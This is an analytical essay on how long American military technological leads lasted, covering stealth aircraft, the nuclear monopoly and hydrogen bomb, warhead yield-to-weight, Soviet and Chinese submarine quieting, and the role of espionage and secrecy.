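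Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that made earlier ones obsolete, in 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship in service about three years later. The Gillis compare this with China's attempt to match American stealth fighters a century later. China was still struggling when they wrote, despite plenty of help. *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) points out that a Soviet physicist had published the theory of radar scattering in 1962, that China had examined the wreck of an F-117 shot down over Serbia, and that Chinese hackers had targeted American stealth secrets since the 2000s. Yet the Gillis judged the United States "still unrivaled in stealth technology".

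Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the article in the same journal that fall, and the Gillis replied (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues 2019, *Correspondence*).

In the battleship comparison, Germany might have caught up faster than China because battleships were simpler than stealth aircraft or because it started closer to the leader, and two cases can't separate these explanations. Germany in 1906 was already one of the world's leading industrial powers and built its own large warships, while China in 2005 still bought its best fighter engines from Russia. Using the F-22 as the standard could also mislead, because if China wanted a long-range interceptor, some of the differences that look like failed imitation were intentional.

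Seven years on, the Gillis' argument holds up best for engines and less well for the aircraft as a whole. China had the money, the motive and years of access to Russian engines, but by December 2026 it still had not visibly put the WS-15 into ordinary frontline J-20s. J-20 production, however, rose about sixfold between 2020 and 2025, from 20 a year to 120, while the design matured. In 2019, when China had about 50 J-20s, a reader could reasonably have expected it to make little progress.

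Their theory allows for slow imitation like this, but it explains only why the rival takes so long to catch up. To stay ahead of a rival that lags by 12 years, the leader must field something better within those 12 years. Twenty-one years after the F-22 entered service, the United States had not yet fielded its successor.

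## The short nuclear monopoly and the longer lead in weapon design

The United States lost its nuclear monopoly far sooner than its monopoly in stealth aircraft. For a little over four years, from July 16, 1945 until August 29, 1949, it was the only country that had tested an atomic bomb. The claim that American weapon designers stayed ahead for decades is about making warheads that are lighter, safer and more reliable than a rival's.

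The monopoly gave the United States limited military power because it had so few bombs. It had nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article on a history of the Soviet project by David Holloway of Stanford University. Stalin knew from his spies how small the stockpile was. The American advantage in numbers became much larger after the monopoly ended. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway says the Russian weapons laboratory later studied what the larger arsenals could have done to the Soviet Union. The laboratory concluded that the roughly 1,000 American bombs of 1953 would not have won a war against it, but that the arsenal of 1957, perhaps 5,000 weapons including hydrogen bombs, could have made it a radioactive desert.

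### Stalin's crash program

Soviet physicists were studying nuclear chain reactions by 1939. In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London sent Moscow a British government report concluding that a bomb was feasible within a few years. Nobody acted on it, according to Holloway. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge of it. In early 1945, after more than three years of good intelligence, the project still had perhaps 1,000 people.

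Two weeks after the attack on Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority, and in January 1946 he told Kurchatov to spare no expense. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, in a country that had lost 26 or 27 million in the war. Soviet leaders had been reading for years that a bomb was possible, but they committed the country's resources only after the United States destroyed a city with one, which unavoidably revealed that it worked.

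About half of those 600,000 people were looking for uranium or mining it. Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, had secured 97 percent of the world's known supply. In August 1945 the Soviets did not know where they would get theirs. A Soviet search team found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov said this saved the Soviets a year in building their first experimental reactor. American troops removed ten times as much from a part of Germany about to come under Soviet occupation. In 1946 the Soviets found large deposits in the mountains of East Germany, and Holloway says most of the Soviet project's early uranium came from Eastern Europe.

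Uranium was less rare than Groves believed. Hardly anyone had looked for it before the war because it had few uses, so buying up the known supply could only delay a determined rival. Gordin argues that the obstacles Groves counted on, such as the uranium shortage and the ruined economy, did slow the Soviets. But Groves failed to account for Stalin, who could impose the cost on an impoverished population without unrest and take factories from occupied Europe.

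### How much time espionage saved

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviets copied that design for their first bomb. Yulii Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose the American design because they were under pressure to finish quickly.

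The Soviets had other sources besides Fuchs. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reported that Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes had identified Oscar Seborer, an engineer at Los Alamos, as another spy. Having several spies probably mattered a great deal to Beria, because he feared disinformation and could check their reports against each other.

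Estimates of the time saved center on about two years. Holloway's book, as Carnegie Quarterly summarizes it, estimates that the Soviets would have had a bomb in 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) also mentions estimates of about two years. The Soviets tested an improved bomb in September 1951, with a yield of 38 kilotons against about 22 for the first. That date fits these estimates, although by then their designers had also learned from building the copy.

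Some Soviet intelligence veterans claimed most of the credit for the bomb. Khariton and Smirnov rejected this claim in *The Khariton version* (1993). Khariton was defending his own work, but the project's difficulties support his account. Kurchatov had first promised a bomb for 1947. Even with a description of the American design, the Soviets had to close their first production reactor for a year, and they had no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

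Dennis points out in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that Britain had Fuchs in person, while the Soviets had only his documents. Yet Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952, three years after the Soviets. It had decided to build one only in January 1947, and it put far fewer people on the job. The priority each country gave the bomb seems to have mattered more than access to Fuchs.

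According to Gordin, the Americans took three and a half years to build a bomb, and no later country has done it faster. Yet every later country knew that a bomb would work, and some had stolen or borrowed plans. The Soviets started with a ruined economy and almost no uranium, so they might have needed much longer without that help. Still, knowing that a bomb would work probably mattered mainly because it convinced governments that the money would not be wasted.

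### The race to the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear weapon, gets part of its energy from nuclear fusion and can be hundreds of times as powerful as the first atomic bombs. The Soviet Union was even closer behind the United States in developing the hydrogen bomb than it had been with the atomic bomb.

| Country | First atomic test | First full hydrogen bomb test | Time between the two | Time after the American hydrogen bomb |
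|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7.3 years | none |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6.2 years | 3 years |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5.1 years | 5 years |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2.7 years | 14.6 years |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8.5 years | 15.8 years |

Three years is the better figure for the Soviet gap. It shrinks to nine months if one counts the intermediate kind of weapon that the Soviets tested in August 1953, but that weapon had a yield of only about 400 kilotons, and its design could not be scaled up without limit. The American device of 1952 was about 25 times as powerful. China and France tested hydrogen bombs much later, but they had also started much later. China went from its first atomic bomb to its first hydrogen bomb in less than half the time the Americans had needed. Starting late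 does not guarantee a quick result, though, since France took longer than anyone.

A first test is also different from a first usable weapon. The Soviets dropped their 1955 bomb from an aircraft. The Americans did not test a hydrogen bomb that way until May 1956, but they had stockpiled a few very heavy ones in 1954.

Espionage contributed less to the Soviet hydrogen bomb than to the atomic bomb. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an early American concept, and the Soviet leadership set up two groups to study hydrogen bombs. Only one of them saw his material. Andrei Sakharov, in the other group, came up with the design the Soviets tested in 1953, and Holloway knows of no evidence that intelligence helped him.

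American announcements and explosions had more effect. Soviet scientists recommended a hydrogen bomb program in the summer of 1949, but Beria did nothing until President Truman announced at the end of January 1950 that the United States would build one. Stalin signed the orders within a month. The Soviets learned little from the American test of 1952 and were not sure that it had been thermonuclear. They detected a huge test in the spring of 1954 and soon found the principle of the full hydrogen bomb. In November 1955 the project's leaders wrote to the Politburo that they did not know whether the Americans had had the same idea, but thought so because the American explosions were so large. Holloway takes this as a sign that the Soviets worked out the principle themselves, though under the pressure of competition.

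### Comparing warheads by yield and weight

*Kilotons per kilogram* (Wellerstein 2013) compares warheads by explosive yield per unit of weight. The Nagasaki bomb yielded 0.004 kilotons per kilogram. The American weapons in service when he wrote ranged from about 0.1 to 3, and the practical limit seems to be about 6. All the American weapons that weigh under a ton and yield hundreds of kilotons date from after 1962, when the United States held a large series of tests.

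Larger bombs tend to yield more per kilogram, so a fair comparison of designs has to use weapons of similar weight. In 1961 the Soviets tested the most powerful bomb in history at 50 megatons, half its full design yield. At full yield it would have produced well over 3 kilotons per kilogram, more than the American weapons in service today. Yet American officials concluded that the Soviets had only scaled up an ordinary hydrogen bomb.

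The CIA's director presented a comparison of American and Soviet nuclear weapons to the American military chiefs in July 1963, days before the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except underground ones. The table draws on a transcript of the CIA's *DCI Briefing to Joint Chiefs of Staff* (1963). Each figure is the American yield-to-weight ratio divided by the Soviet one, so a figure above 1 means an American lead.

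| Warhead weight | Before 1961 | After the tests of 1961 and 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 pounds | 5.0 (the American design was still untested) | 3.1 |
| 2,000 pounds | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 4,000 pounds | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 6,000 pounds | 1.25 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 pounds | no Soviet figure | 0.8 |

In 1963 the United States had a large lead in light warheads, while the Soviets were somewhat ahead in heavy ones. The CIA had detected no Soviet thermonuclear device lighter than 600 pounds. But the balance could change quickly. The two countries were nearly equal in 2,000-pound warheads before 1961, but by 1963 the American yield-to-weight ratio was almost double the Soviet one. At 6,000 pounds the Soviets went from behind to ahead over the same period, and the United States had run no tests that improved its stockpile in that class.

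The CIA worked out these figures from the radioactive debris of Soviet tests and from instruments that measured the explosions from a distance. It put the error at 20 to 30 percent for yields above 100 kilotons and at 40 to 100 percent for smaller ones. Errors of this size can't explain a three-to-one American lead in light warheads, but they might account for the Soviet lead in heavy ones.

The agency also said it tended to credit the Soviets with as much capability as the data allowed. It thought they could make a 100-megaton warhead weighing about 25,000 pounds. The bomb they had tested in 1961 weighed 60,000 pounds, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *An unearthly spectacle* (2021), and a heavy casing would account for only part of the difference. Sykes concluded in *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons* (1987) that analysts had generally overestimated Soviet yields.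 Both errors made Soviet designs look better than they were, so the American lead may have been larger than the CIA believed.

### Heavier missiles and different requirements

Soviet designers may also have had less need to save weight, because their missiles could carry heavier warheads. By the CIA's figures, the warhead on the SS-7, the main intercontinental missile the Soviets were deploying in 1963, was about five times as heavy as the American Minuteman's and two and a half times as powerful. The CIA also thought that the Soviets wanted to use as little fissionable material as possible in each weapon, which made their battlefield weapons larger, heavier and less mobile than American ones. Saving material would have made sense, because the Soviet Union had struggled to find uranium.

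On the other hand, the Soviets may have built large missiles because their early warheads were heavy. They designed the SS-6 to carry a massive hydrogen bomb across the world, and the rocket was powerful enough to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. Once they had such rockets, they had less need for lighter warheads.

Submarines are a better test because the missile has to fit inside the boat, which gave the Soviets a strong reason to want a lighter warhead. At first they did not have one. The SS-N-4, an early Soviet submarine missile, carried a warhead about five times as heavy as that of the American Polaris and had a quarter of its range or less, though differences in the rockets explain some of this.

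Another rough measure is how many warheads each missile carries. The United States began deploying the Minuteman III, with three warheads, in 1970. The Soviet Union deployed its first missile of this kind in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force, according to Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008). By this measure the Soviets were only four years behind. Their later SS-18 carried up to ten warheads, but it was far larger than the Minuteman III, so the count reflects the size of the missile as much as the design of the warheads.

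There is much less evidence on safety. The United States began fitting weapons with coded locks to prevent unauthorized use in the early 1960s, and from the late 1970s introduced explosives that are far less likely to go off in a fire or crash. It left these explosives out of its main submarine warheads, partly to save weight. Too little is public about Soviet warheads to say whether they were more dangerous to handle or less reliable than American ones.

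The public record therefore shows a large American lead in light warheads in the early 1960s, but not that it lasted for decades. The CIA expected the lead to be temporary, and told the military chiefs that the Soviets could overcome it with some years of unlimited underground testing and that both countries would eventually approach the same physical limits. According to Wellerstein, France reached the American range of yield for weight by the 1970s, apparently with some American help. The Pentagon's later lists of American technological leads left out warheads, which also suggests that the gap had narrowed.

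Limits on testing may have slowed the Soviets down. Sykes found that the Soviets had restrained the development of their own strategic warheads by keeping to treaty limits on their tests. Stalin could end the American monopoly by giving one project everything it needed, because the Americans had already shown that a bomb would work. But even knowing that a lighter warhead was possible, Soviet designers had to test one design after another to learn how far they could trim their own.

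## How the lead in submarine quieting was built and lost

The American lead in submarine quieting is easier to date than the lead in warheads. It began around 1960, when the US Navy built its first quiet nuclear submarines. It was mostly gone by the mid-1980s, when the Soviets had a submarine about as quiet as most of the American fleet, a situation Cote calls acoustic parity.

### Why the first nuclear submarines were loud

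The Navy wanted nuclear power so that a submarine would never have to come up for air. A diesel submarine has to raise a snorkel, an air pipe, to run its engines and recharge its batteries, and radar can find it then. The first nuclear submarine, USS Nautilus, had no such weakness. In one exercise in 1955 it made simulated attacks on 16 ships, and it covered 219 nautical miles in just over ten hours to catch an aircraft carrier steaming away from it. It could also outrun the homing torpedoes of the time. Cote judges that Nautilus undid almost all the Navy's progress in ten years of learning to hunt diesel submarines, and the Soviets were bound to build nuclear submarines too.

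But Nautilus was loud. Its coolant pumps ran day and night, and in the early nuclear boats the machinery sat directly on the hull. SOSUS, the Navy's seabed listening network, was good at detecting this kind of steady noise. The Navy installed a test array in the Bahamas in 1951, and by 1958 the network covered both American coasts and Hawaii. In 1961 the East Coast arrays tracked an American missile submarine, USS George Washington, across the Atlantic to the United Kingdom. In July 1962 an array off Barbados detected a Soviet nuclear submarine passing between Greenland and Britain, roughly 6,000 kilometers away.

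SOSUS could locate a submarine only to within an area, often a large one. Aircraft or other submarines then had to find it, and a submarine that hunts by listening has to be quiet itself. Around 1960 the Navy tried two ways to make submarines quieter. USS Tullibee used electric drive, which eliminated the noisy reduction gears. According to a 1961 fleet report, it heard targets more than 100 miles away, but it could barely reach 20 knots. USS Thresher kept its gears and put the machinery on a vibration-damping raft. This made it a few knots slower, but every later American class descends from it.

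The Soviets deployed 55 first-generation nuclear submarines between 1958 and 1968. Each had two reactors, two fast-turning propellers and a double hull, all of which added noise.

### Learning by hunting American submarines

The US Navy learned quieting largely by hunting its own boats. Designers tried to build submarines that SOSUS could not detect, while SOSUS engineers tried to detect them anyway. During Thresher's early trials, this contest revealed tones at the rate the propeller blades turned, which nobody had dealt with. SOSUS also picked up American submarines that had become noisier because machinery was wearing out. In an annual exercise called Big Daddy, American attack submarines hunted one another, and analysts used the results to predict how the submarines would do against the Soviets.

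Robert Morse, the Navy's assistant secretary for research and development, told a House committee in February 1965 that the lead came from attention to every piece of machinery, how it was mounted, and every pipe that connected it to the sea. He thought the Navy would not have made this progress without being able to measure its own submarines and knowing that noise was their weak point. When the committee asked whether the Soviets would eventually do the same, Morse said they would, because there were "no secrets or no real magic" in the technology. Turning it into working submarines was harder, and had taken the Americans many gradual steps and few big jumps.

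Morse had a budget to defend, which gave him a reason to describe the lead as fragile. But he said this in a hearing that Congress published, 13 years before the Soviets fielded a submarine whose quietness surprised the Navy. A Soviet reader would have learned where the American advantage came from, though not which pump was causing which tone. To find that out, the Soviets needed good measurements of their own boats and someone trying hard to find those boats. Cote thinks they lacked the second, because their designers did not think about submarines from the hunter's side.

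### From the second Soviet generation to Akula

The second generation of Soviet nuclear submarines began to enter service in 1968. It included the classes NATO called Victor, an attack submarine; Charlie, which carried anti-ship missiles; and Yankee, which carried ballistic missiles. These boats were still easy to hear, and by some measures the American advantage had grown by the early 1970s. The American Sturgeon class of 1967 was quieter than Thresher and again gave up some speed for it. Sturgeons were quiet enough to routinely follow Soviet submarines without being detected. In the spring of 1978 one of them, USS Batfish, trailed a Yankee in the Atlantic.

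The Victor III, a heavily modified version of the Soviet Victor submarine, appeared in 1978, but the U.S. Navy did not realize how quiet it was until 1981. Admiral James Watkins, the Navy's top officer, told the Senate in 1984 that American towed arrays, long lines of microphones trailed behind a ship or submarine, could still detect it by the low-frequency tones of its propeller. Cote infers that the Soviets had already suppressed the higher-frequency tones from the machinery, probably with rafts like Thresher's. If so, the Soviets began using rafts about 18 years after the Americans, although the evidence is American testimony rather than Soviet records.

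The Soviets launched the first Akula attack submarine in 1984. Its steady tones were weaker than the rest of its noise, so splitting the sound into narrow bands no longer did much to help detect it at long range. The rest of its noise was close or equal to that of the Sturgeons and the early boats of the Los Angeles class, which entered service from 1976. Akulas carrying nuclear cruise missiles soon patrolled far from home, and one participant told Cote that the entire Navy had to deploy to track a single submarine.

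The fielding lag therefore depends on which American submarine Akula is compared with. It came 24 years after Thresher and 17 years after the Sturgeons it matched, but only eight years after the first Los Angeles boats. The gap probably closed so fast at the end because quieting has diminishing returns. When a submarine is no louder than the sea around it, making it quieter gains little, so a rival that is still improving catches up. Admiral Kinnard McKee, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, told Congress in 1986 that American and Soviet submarines would eventually converge because nobody would be able to find either.

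Only part of the Soviet fleet reached parity. The newest Los Angeles boats were still quieter than Akula, and most Soviet submarines, including those that carried ballistic missiles, were much noisier. The Soviet Union collapsed before it could replace them, so the US Navy never faced a Soviet fleet made up entirely of quiet boats.

In February 1992 the Los Angeles-class submarine USS Baton Rouge collided off Murmansk with a Russian Sierra-class attack submarine, of the same generation as the Akula. Miasnikov (1993), in *Submarine Collision off Murmansk*, concluded that the two boats had most likely been listening passively and could hear each other only at very short range. That is consistent with a much smaller American advantage, but a single collision is weak evidence, and another American submarine, USS Drum, had already hit a Victor III in 1981.

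### Published noise figures

Miasnikov's *The Future of Russia's Strategic Nuclear Forces* has the best public estimates of how loud Soviet submarines were. The table gives the strongest steady tones, in decibels on the usual underwater scale, from submarines moving slowly and trying to be quiet. All but Akula carried ballistic missiles.

| Submarine | In service from | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|
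| Hotel | 1960 | 140–145 dB |
| Yankee | late 1960s | 135–140 dB |
| Delta I | 1973 | 130–135 dB |
| Delta III | 1976 | 125–130 dB |
| Delta IV | mid-1980s | 120 dB |
| Akula | mid-1980s | 110 dB |

By these figures, Akula was 30 to 35 decibels quieter than Hotel. Where sound spreads evenly in all directions, the same listener would have had to be 32 to 56 times closer to hear Akula than to hear Hotel.

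The table's figures are estimates, because the real ones are secret. Miasnikov assumed that, as a rule, each new class of missile submarine was 5 decibels quieter than the one before. The steady fall in the table partly reflects that assumption, and it fits poorly with his own statement that Soviet missile submarines made real progress on noise only in the 1980s. Noise also varies within a class. He cites specialists who think a submarine gets about 5 decibels louder over its life as its machinery wears, and he estimates that a submarine in transit is 15 to 20 decibels louder than the same boat moving very slowly. An Akula in transit might be as loud as a Delta III moving slowly to avoid detection. He gives no figures for American submarines, so the table can't show how large the American lead was in decibels.

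### Walker, Toshiba and the dates

The end of the lead is often blamed on Soviet spying. The National Interest's *Victor III*, for example, attributes that submarine's improvements to John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who sold secrets to Moscow. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway are also often blamed, because they broke Western export rules to sell the Soviets computer-controlled milling machines that could cut large propellers very precisely.

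| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 1967 | Walker begins selling the Soviets material for reading coded Navy messages |
| 1968 | The second generation enters service, still noisy |
| 1976 | New Delta submarines go to sea, still noisy |
| 1978 | Victor III enters service, much quieter |
| 1982–1983 | Toshiba's large propeller-milling machines arrive, with Kongsberg controls |
| 1984 | The Soviets launch the first Akula |
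| May 1985 | The FBI arrests Walker |

Toshiba's machines can't have made the Victor III quieter, because it was at sea more than four years before they arrived, but they could have helped quiet the Akula. Cote says they let the Soviets make propellers with swept-back blades, which weaken the blade-rate tones that still gave the Victor III away. Soviet designers had been working on the Akula since the 1970s, and the machines arrived only a year or two before the first one was launched. That was too late to shape the submarine's design, but a shipyard can change a propeller late. Without Toshiba's machines, the Akula would probably still have had quiet machinery, but SOSUS might have kept detecting its propeller for some years.

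Miasnikov also credits better manufacturing of both gears and propellers, but doesn't say where the tools came from. He cites specialists who claimed that cutting gear teeth to within 0.01 millimeters instead of 0.1 made a submarine 30 to 40 decibels quieter. This claim can hardly be true of the whole submarine, because the reduction is as large as the entire improvement from Hotel to Akula in his table, but it may be true of gear noise alone.

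The dates fit Walker better, since he had been spying for about ten years when the Victor III appeared, long enough to influence a design. But he mainly sold the means to read American messages. The Soviets could learn from those messages how easily the US Navy was following their submarines without learning how to build quieter ones. In the late 1970s they began keeping their missile submarines close to home and guarding them with their best attack submarines. According to Cote, this puzzled American naval intelligence until 1985, when the Navy uncovered Walker's ring and concluded that his information had shown Moscow how vulnerable the missile submarines were.

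Walker may therefore have helped persuade the Soviets to pay for quieting, but that doesn't explain why they had given it a low priority until then. His warnings did not work quickly, since the Deltas that went to sea in 1976, more than eight years after he started, were still loud. Neither Walker nor Toshiba accounts for the main change in the Victor III, the suppression of machinery noise. The Americans had achieved this by 1960 and explained it in outline to Congress in 1965.

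### China's nuclear submarines

China started its nuclear submarine program in 1958 and asked the Soviet Union for help, but Moscow repeatedly refused. The first boat, a Type 091, entered service in 1974. In *People's Liberation Army Navy Nuclear Submarines*, Carlson (2023) matches each Chinese class since then with the Soviet class he thinks was about as noisy. The table shows his matches alongside the approximate dates of the first boats.

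| Chinese attack submarine | First boat | Soviet submarine of similar noise | First boat | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 091 | 1974 | November | 1958 | 16 years |
| Type 093 | 2006 | Victor I | 1968 | 38 years |
| Type 093A, last version | 2017 | Victor III | 1978 | 39 years |
| Type 095 | not in service by late 2026 | Akula I or Improved Akula I (forecast) | 1984 | at least 42 years |

The gap more than doubled between the first two Chinese classes, partly because China built no nuclear submarines from 1988 to 1998. The gap has barely changed since, so China has been quieting its submarines at about the same pace as the Soviets did from 1968 on.

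In 2009 a report by the US Office of Naval Intelligence ranked Chinese and Russian submarines by noise. Kristensen, a nuclear weapons analyst, believed it was the first official description of their noise levels to become public. The report rated China's new missile submarine, the Type 094, noisier than the Russian Delta III of the 1970s, and predicted that the future Type 095 would be noisier than the first Akulas. Wu (2011), in *Survivability of China's Sea-Based Nuclear Forces*, also found the Type 094 noisy, and vulnerable even in shallow water. Earlier American estimates had been more favorable to China. According to Carlson, a 1996 estimate put the Type 093 close to the Victor III because it assumed a lot of Russian help, and the Office of Naval Intelligence downgraded the submarine in 2009 after collecting data on it. The Americans had, by contrast, underestimated Soviet progress toward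 a first atomic bomb.

Russian help began in the mid-1990s. China received its first two Russian diesel submarines of the improved Kilo type in 1997 and 1998, and Carlson believes it had copied the air-cushioned mounts under their machinery by about 2004. He thinks China bought a better mount, which Russia uses on its Akula submarines, in 2002 or 2003 and had its own version by about 2010. The first Type 093A, which he thinks used the earlier copy, did not appear until 2015, and the version with the better mounts followed in 2017. By his dates, China took about seven years to copy each mount and at least as long again to get it into a new submarine.

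A small hull also limited what the mounts could do. The Type 093's pressure hull, the inner hull that withstands the water pressure, is at most 9 meters across, which Carlson considers too narrow for a large raft. In January 2018 a Japanese destroyer and patrol aircraft followed a Type 093A for two days near the Senkaku Islands. The submarine was moving at 5 to 7 knots, which suggests to Carlson that they were tracking it by its steady tones even at this low speed.

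The Type 095 is meant to solve this problem with a larger hull. In *A Brief Technical History of PLAN Nuclear Submarines*, a report for the US Naval War College, Carlson and Wang (2023) judged that the Type 095 and the Type 096 missile submarine could approach the Improved Akula I in quieting. They expected the Type 095 to have a full raft and a pumpjet, a propulsor whose blades turn inside a casing. RUSI's *Chinese Submarine Warfare* (2025) reached a similar view. It traced the new reactor to a Russian design but noted that Russia had since moved on to a quieter, more compact one.

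Satellite images from 2026 support parts of this forecast. They show a new submarine at the Huludao shipyard, about 110 meters long and 12 wide. Rahmat (2026), in *Satellite image confirms pumpjet propulsor on China's Type 095 SSN*, identified the pumpjet in a September 1 picture of the boat in dry dock. The width matters more for quieting. Carlson had assumed a double hull 13 meters wide around an 11-meter pressure hull. A similar layout in a 12-meter submarine would leave about 10 meters for the pressure hull, more than the Type 093 has but less than Akula's 10.9. RUSI expects a single hull, which would leave more room for a raft.

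Janes, the defense publisher that analyzed the satellite image, acknowledged that satellites cannot measure how much noise the submarine makes, according to 蕃新聞's *解放軍095核潛艦曝光 衛星首見泵噴推進器、X型尾舵* (2026). This boat also may not be the Type 095. Beijing Bulletin's *Chinese military expands its underwater predator fleet* reported in June that another new submarine, longer, narrower and almost without a conning tower, had appeared in Shanghai, and that either boat might be the Type 095. In February, Arthur wrote in *China’s new nuclear submarine breaks cover amid shipbuilding spree* (2026) that American submarines were still considered superior.

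The comparison between nuclear submarines may matter less close to China. RUSI counts about 48 Chinese diesel-electric attack submarines, and nearly half have engines that need no outside air, so they can stay submerged for longer. These submarines lack the endurance for long ocean patrols, but they have little need for it in the waters around Taiwan, where they are quieter than nuclear submarines.

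## What secrecy protected and what it did not

Outsiders can know that a weapon exists while knowing little about its performance, as with China's newest submarine. A country with a new weapon can try to hide five things, and for stealth these became known at very different times.

| What a country can hide | In the case of stealth | When outsiders learned it |
|---|---|---|
| That the program exists | The United States was developing stealth aircraft | 1975 |
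| The principle | Engineers can calculate how a shape scatters radar waves, and so choose a shape that sends them away from the receiver | 1962 |
| Performance | The radar cross-section from each angle and at each frequency | Not yet, apart from guesses |
| Detailed design | The exact shape, structure and coatings | In part: the F-117's wreckage in 1999, F-35 data from about 2007 |
| Manufacturing process | How to make the parts and coatings accurately enough | In part, through people who had done such work |

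### A principle published in Moscow

The principle came from the Soviet Union. Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at the Soviet Defense Ministry's main radar institute, published a theory in 1962 that filled a gap in physical optics, the method analysts later used on the J-20. He showed how to calculate the extra electric currents that a radar wave creates near sharp edges, and how to add their echo to the rest of the reflection.

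Radar reflections from an aircraft's edges matter far more on a stealthy aircraft than on an ordinary one. Suppose an aircraft has a radar cross-section of 1 square meter, of which the edges contribute 0.01. A designer who ignores the edges is wrong by 1 percent. But if the goal is 0.0001 square meters, the edges alone return 100 times too much energy.

According to Richelson (2013), the Soviet authorities did not classify Ufimtsev's work, and the US Air Force translated it in 1971. A radar specialist at Lockheed brought it to Ben Rich, head of the Skunk Works, the company's secret projects division. Rich later called it the Rosetta Stone of stealth. Northrop's engineers also used the theory. *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth* (Collier 2026) adds that Northrop's early work on applying the theory to aircraft was also unclassified, and that the Air Force gave Lockheed,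 Northrop's competitor, access to it.

Ufimtsev's own institute tried to apply the theory to airplanes, but the Soviet military was not interested. CIA's *Soviet Work on Radar Cross Section Reduction* (1984) judged from open Soviet publications that the Soviets understood the theory about as well as the Americans did. Yet the agency was certain that the Soviets had no stealth program in the 1970s. It expected that by the end of the 1980s they would field some older aircraft with absorbing materials added, which would reduce the radar cross-section from the front to a tenth of the usual. That would cut detection range by 44 percent, while the Americans had aimed for a 90 percent reduction.

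### Leaks and official disclosure

The Pentagon at first classified the stealth program as Confidential, the lowest level of secrecy. By Westwick's account, it made stealth a special access program in 1976, which limited who could know about it more tightly than ordinary secrecy rules did. Collier dates the tight secrecy to 1977 and says William Perry, then the Pentagon's research chief, insisted on it. Under the rules of the time, research was supposed to stay unclassified unless it was an unusually significant breakthrough that other nations did not know about. Stealth qualified as such a breakthrough, even though an important part of the theory had come from Moscow.

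By then it was too late to hide the program's existence. The Soviets had learned of it by 1975 from American trade magazines such as Aviation Week. In July 1976 another trade publication, Aerospace Daily, reported that Lockheed was building a one-man stealth aircraft in Burbank under a $90 million DARPA program, according to The Christian Science Monitor's 1980 article *'Stealth' plane*. Lockheed flew Have Blue 17 months after the Aerospace Daily report.

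Defense Secretary Harold Brown confirmed the stealth program on August 22, 1980, and said leaks had forced him to. One leak seems to have come from his own department. According to *Recipient of Leak on 'Stealth' Calls It a Political Move*, the editor of Armed Forces Journal told a House subcommittee that a senior defense official had briefed him at least two days before the full armed services committees heard anything. An adviser to Ronald Reagan, who was running against President Carter, accused the administration of revealing stealth to deflect criticism of its defense record.

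Brown disclosed the technology but not the F-117. The Pentagon did not acknowledge that aircraft until November 1988, seven years after its first flight and five years after it became operational. It had not told even the British until late 1985. Journalists wrote about the aircraft well before the official announcement. *What You Don't See Is What You Get*, an article from May 1986, complained that the government was hiding the cost of at least 50 Lockheed stealth strike fighters.

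The Soviets knew the principle 21 years before the F-117 became operational, and knew of the program eight years before. No rival fielded a stealth aircraft until 2017. Secrecy about the principle and the program's existence can't have sustained the American lead, because both were known before the lead began.

Hiding the program better might still have delayed the Soviets' start. They had Ufimtsev's theory for years without acting on it, and the CIA thought the Soviets probably stepped up their research in the early 1980s because of obvious American interest. Stalin had read his spies' reports on the atomic bomb for years before Hiroshima moved him to act. But the American monopoly on stealth lasted another 26 years after the F-117's attacks on Baghdad in 1991 showed everyone that it worked.

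### What the Soviets could not learn from magazines

An article in a Soviet air defense journal shows how much a reader could learn about stealth from the foreign press. Ionov (1983), in *On the Program to Design 'Invisible' Aircraft*, wrote that the details of stealth were classified but that its basic principles had been widely discussed abroad. He correctly described Northrop's bomber, the future B-2, as a flying wing with its engines in the central part of the wing. He was also right that weakening the radar echo by 12 decibels would halve the detection range.

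The largest reduction Ionov worked out was 20 decibels, a factor of 100, while the American goal was a factor of 10,000. A 100-fold reduction cuts the area a radar covers to a tenth, and a 10,000-fold reduction cuts it to a hundredth, so Soviet planners who prepared for the smaller reduction would have had about a tenth of the radars they needed. Ionov was also mostly wrong about Lockheed's aircraft. He described a reconnaissance plane with one engine and exceptionally smooth contours, but the F-117 was an attack aircraft with two engines and flat panels. He thought stealth was still experimental seven months before the first F-117 unit became operational.

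Soviet intelligence may have known more than Ionov could print. But according to Westwick, the CIA did not entirely mind the press leaks, because they mixed fact with fantasy. The highest published guess at the B-2's radar cross-section was five million times the lowest, and that range made it harder for Soviet analysts to work out what they faced.

The CIA returned to the subject in a 1988 paper on Soviet use of the Western press. One reporter, Bill Sweetman, accounted for 40 percent of the references to Western press reports in Soviet literature on stealth, according to The National Interest's *Desperate for Intel, the Soviets Carefully Read One Western Reporter*. The CIA concluded that the Soviets probably understood the American programs well and might already have a prototype. The Soviet Union collapsed three years later without having put a stealth aircraft into service, so it is impossible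 to know what it would have built.

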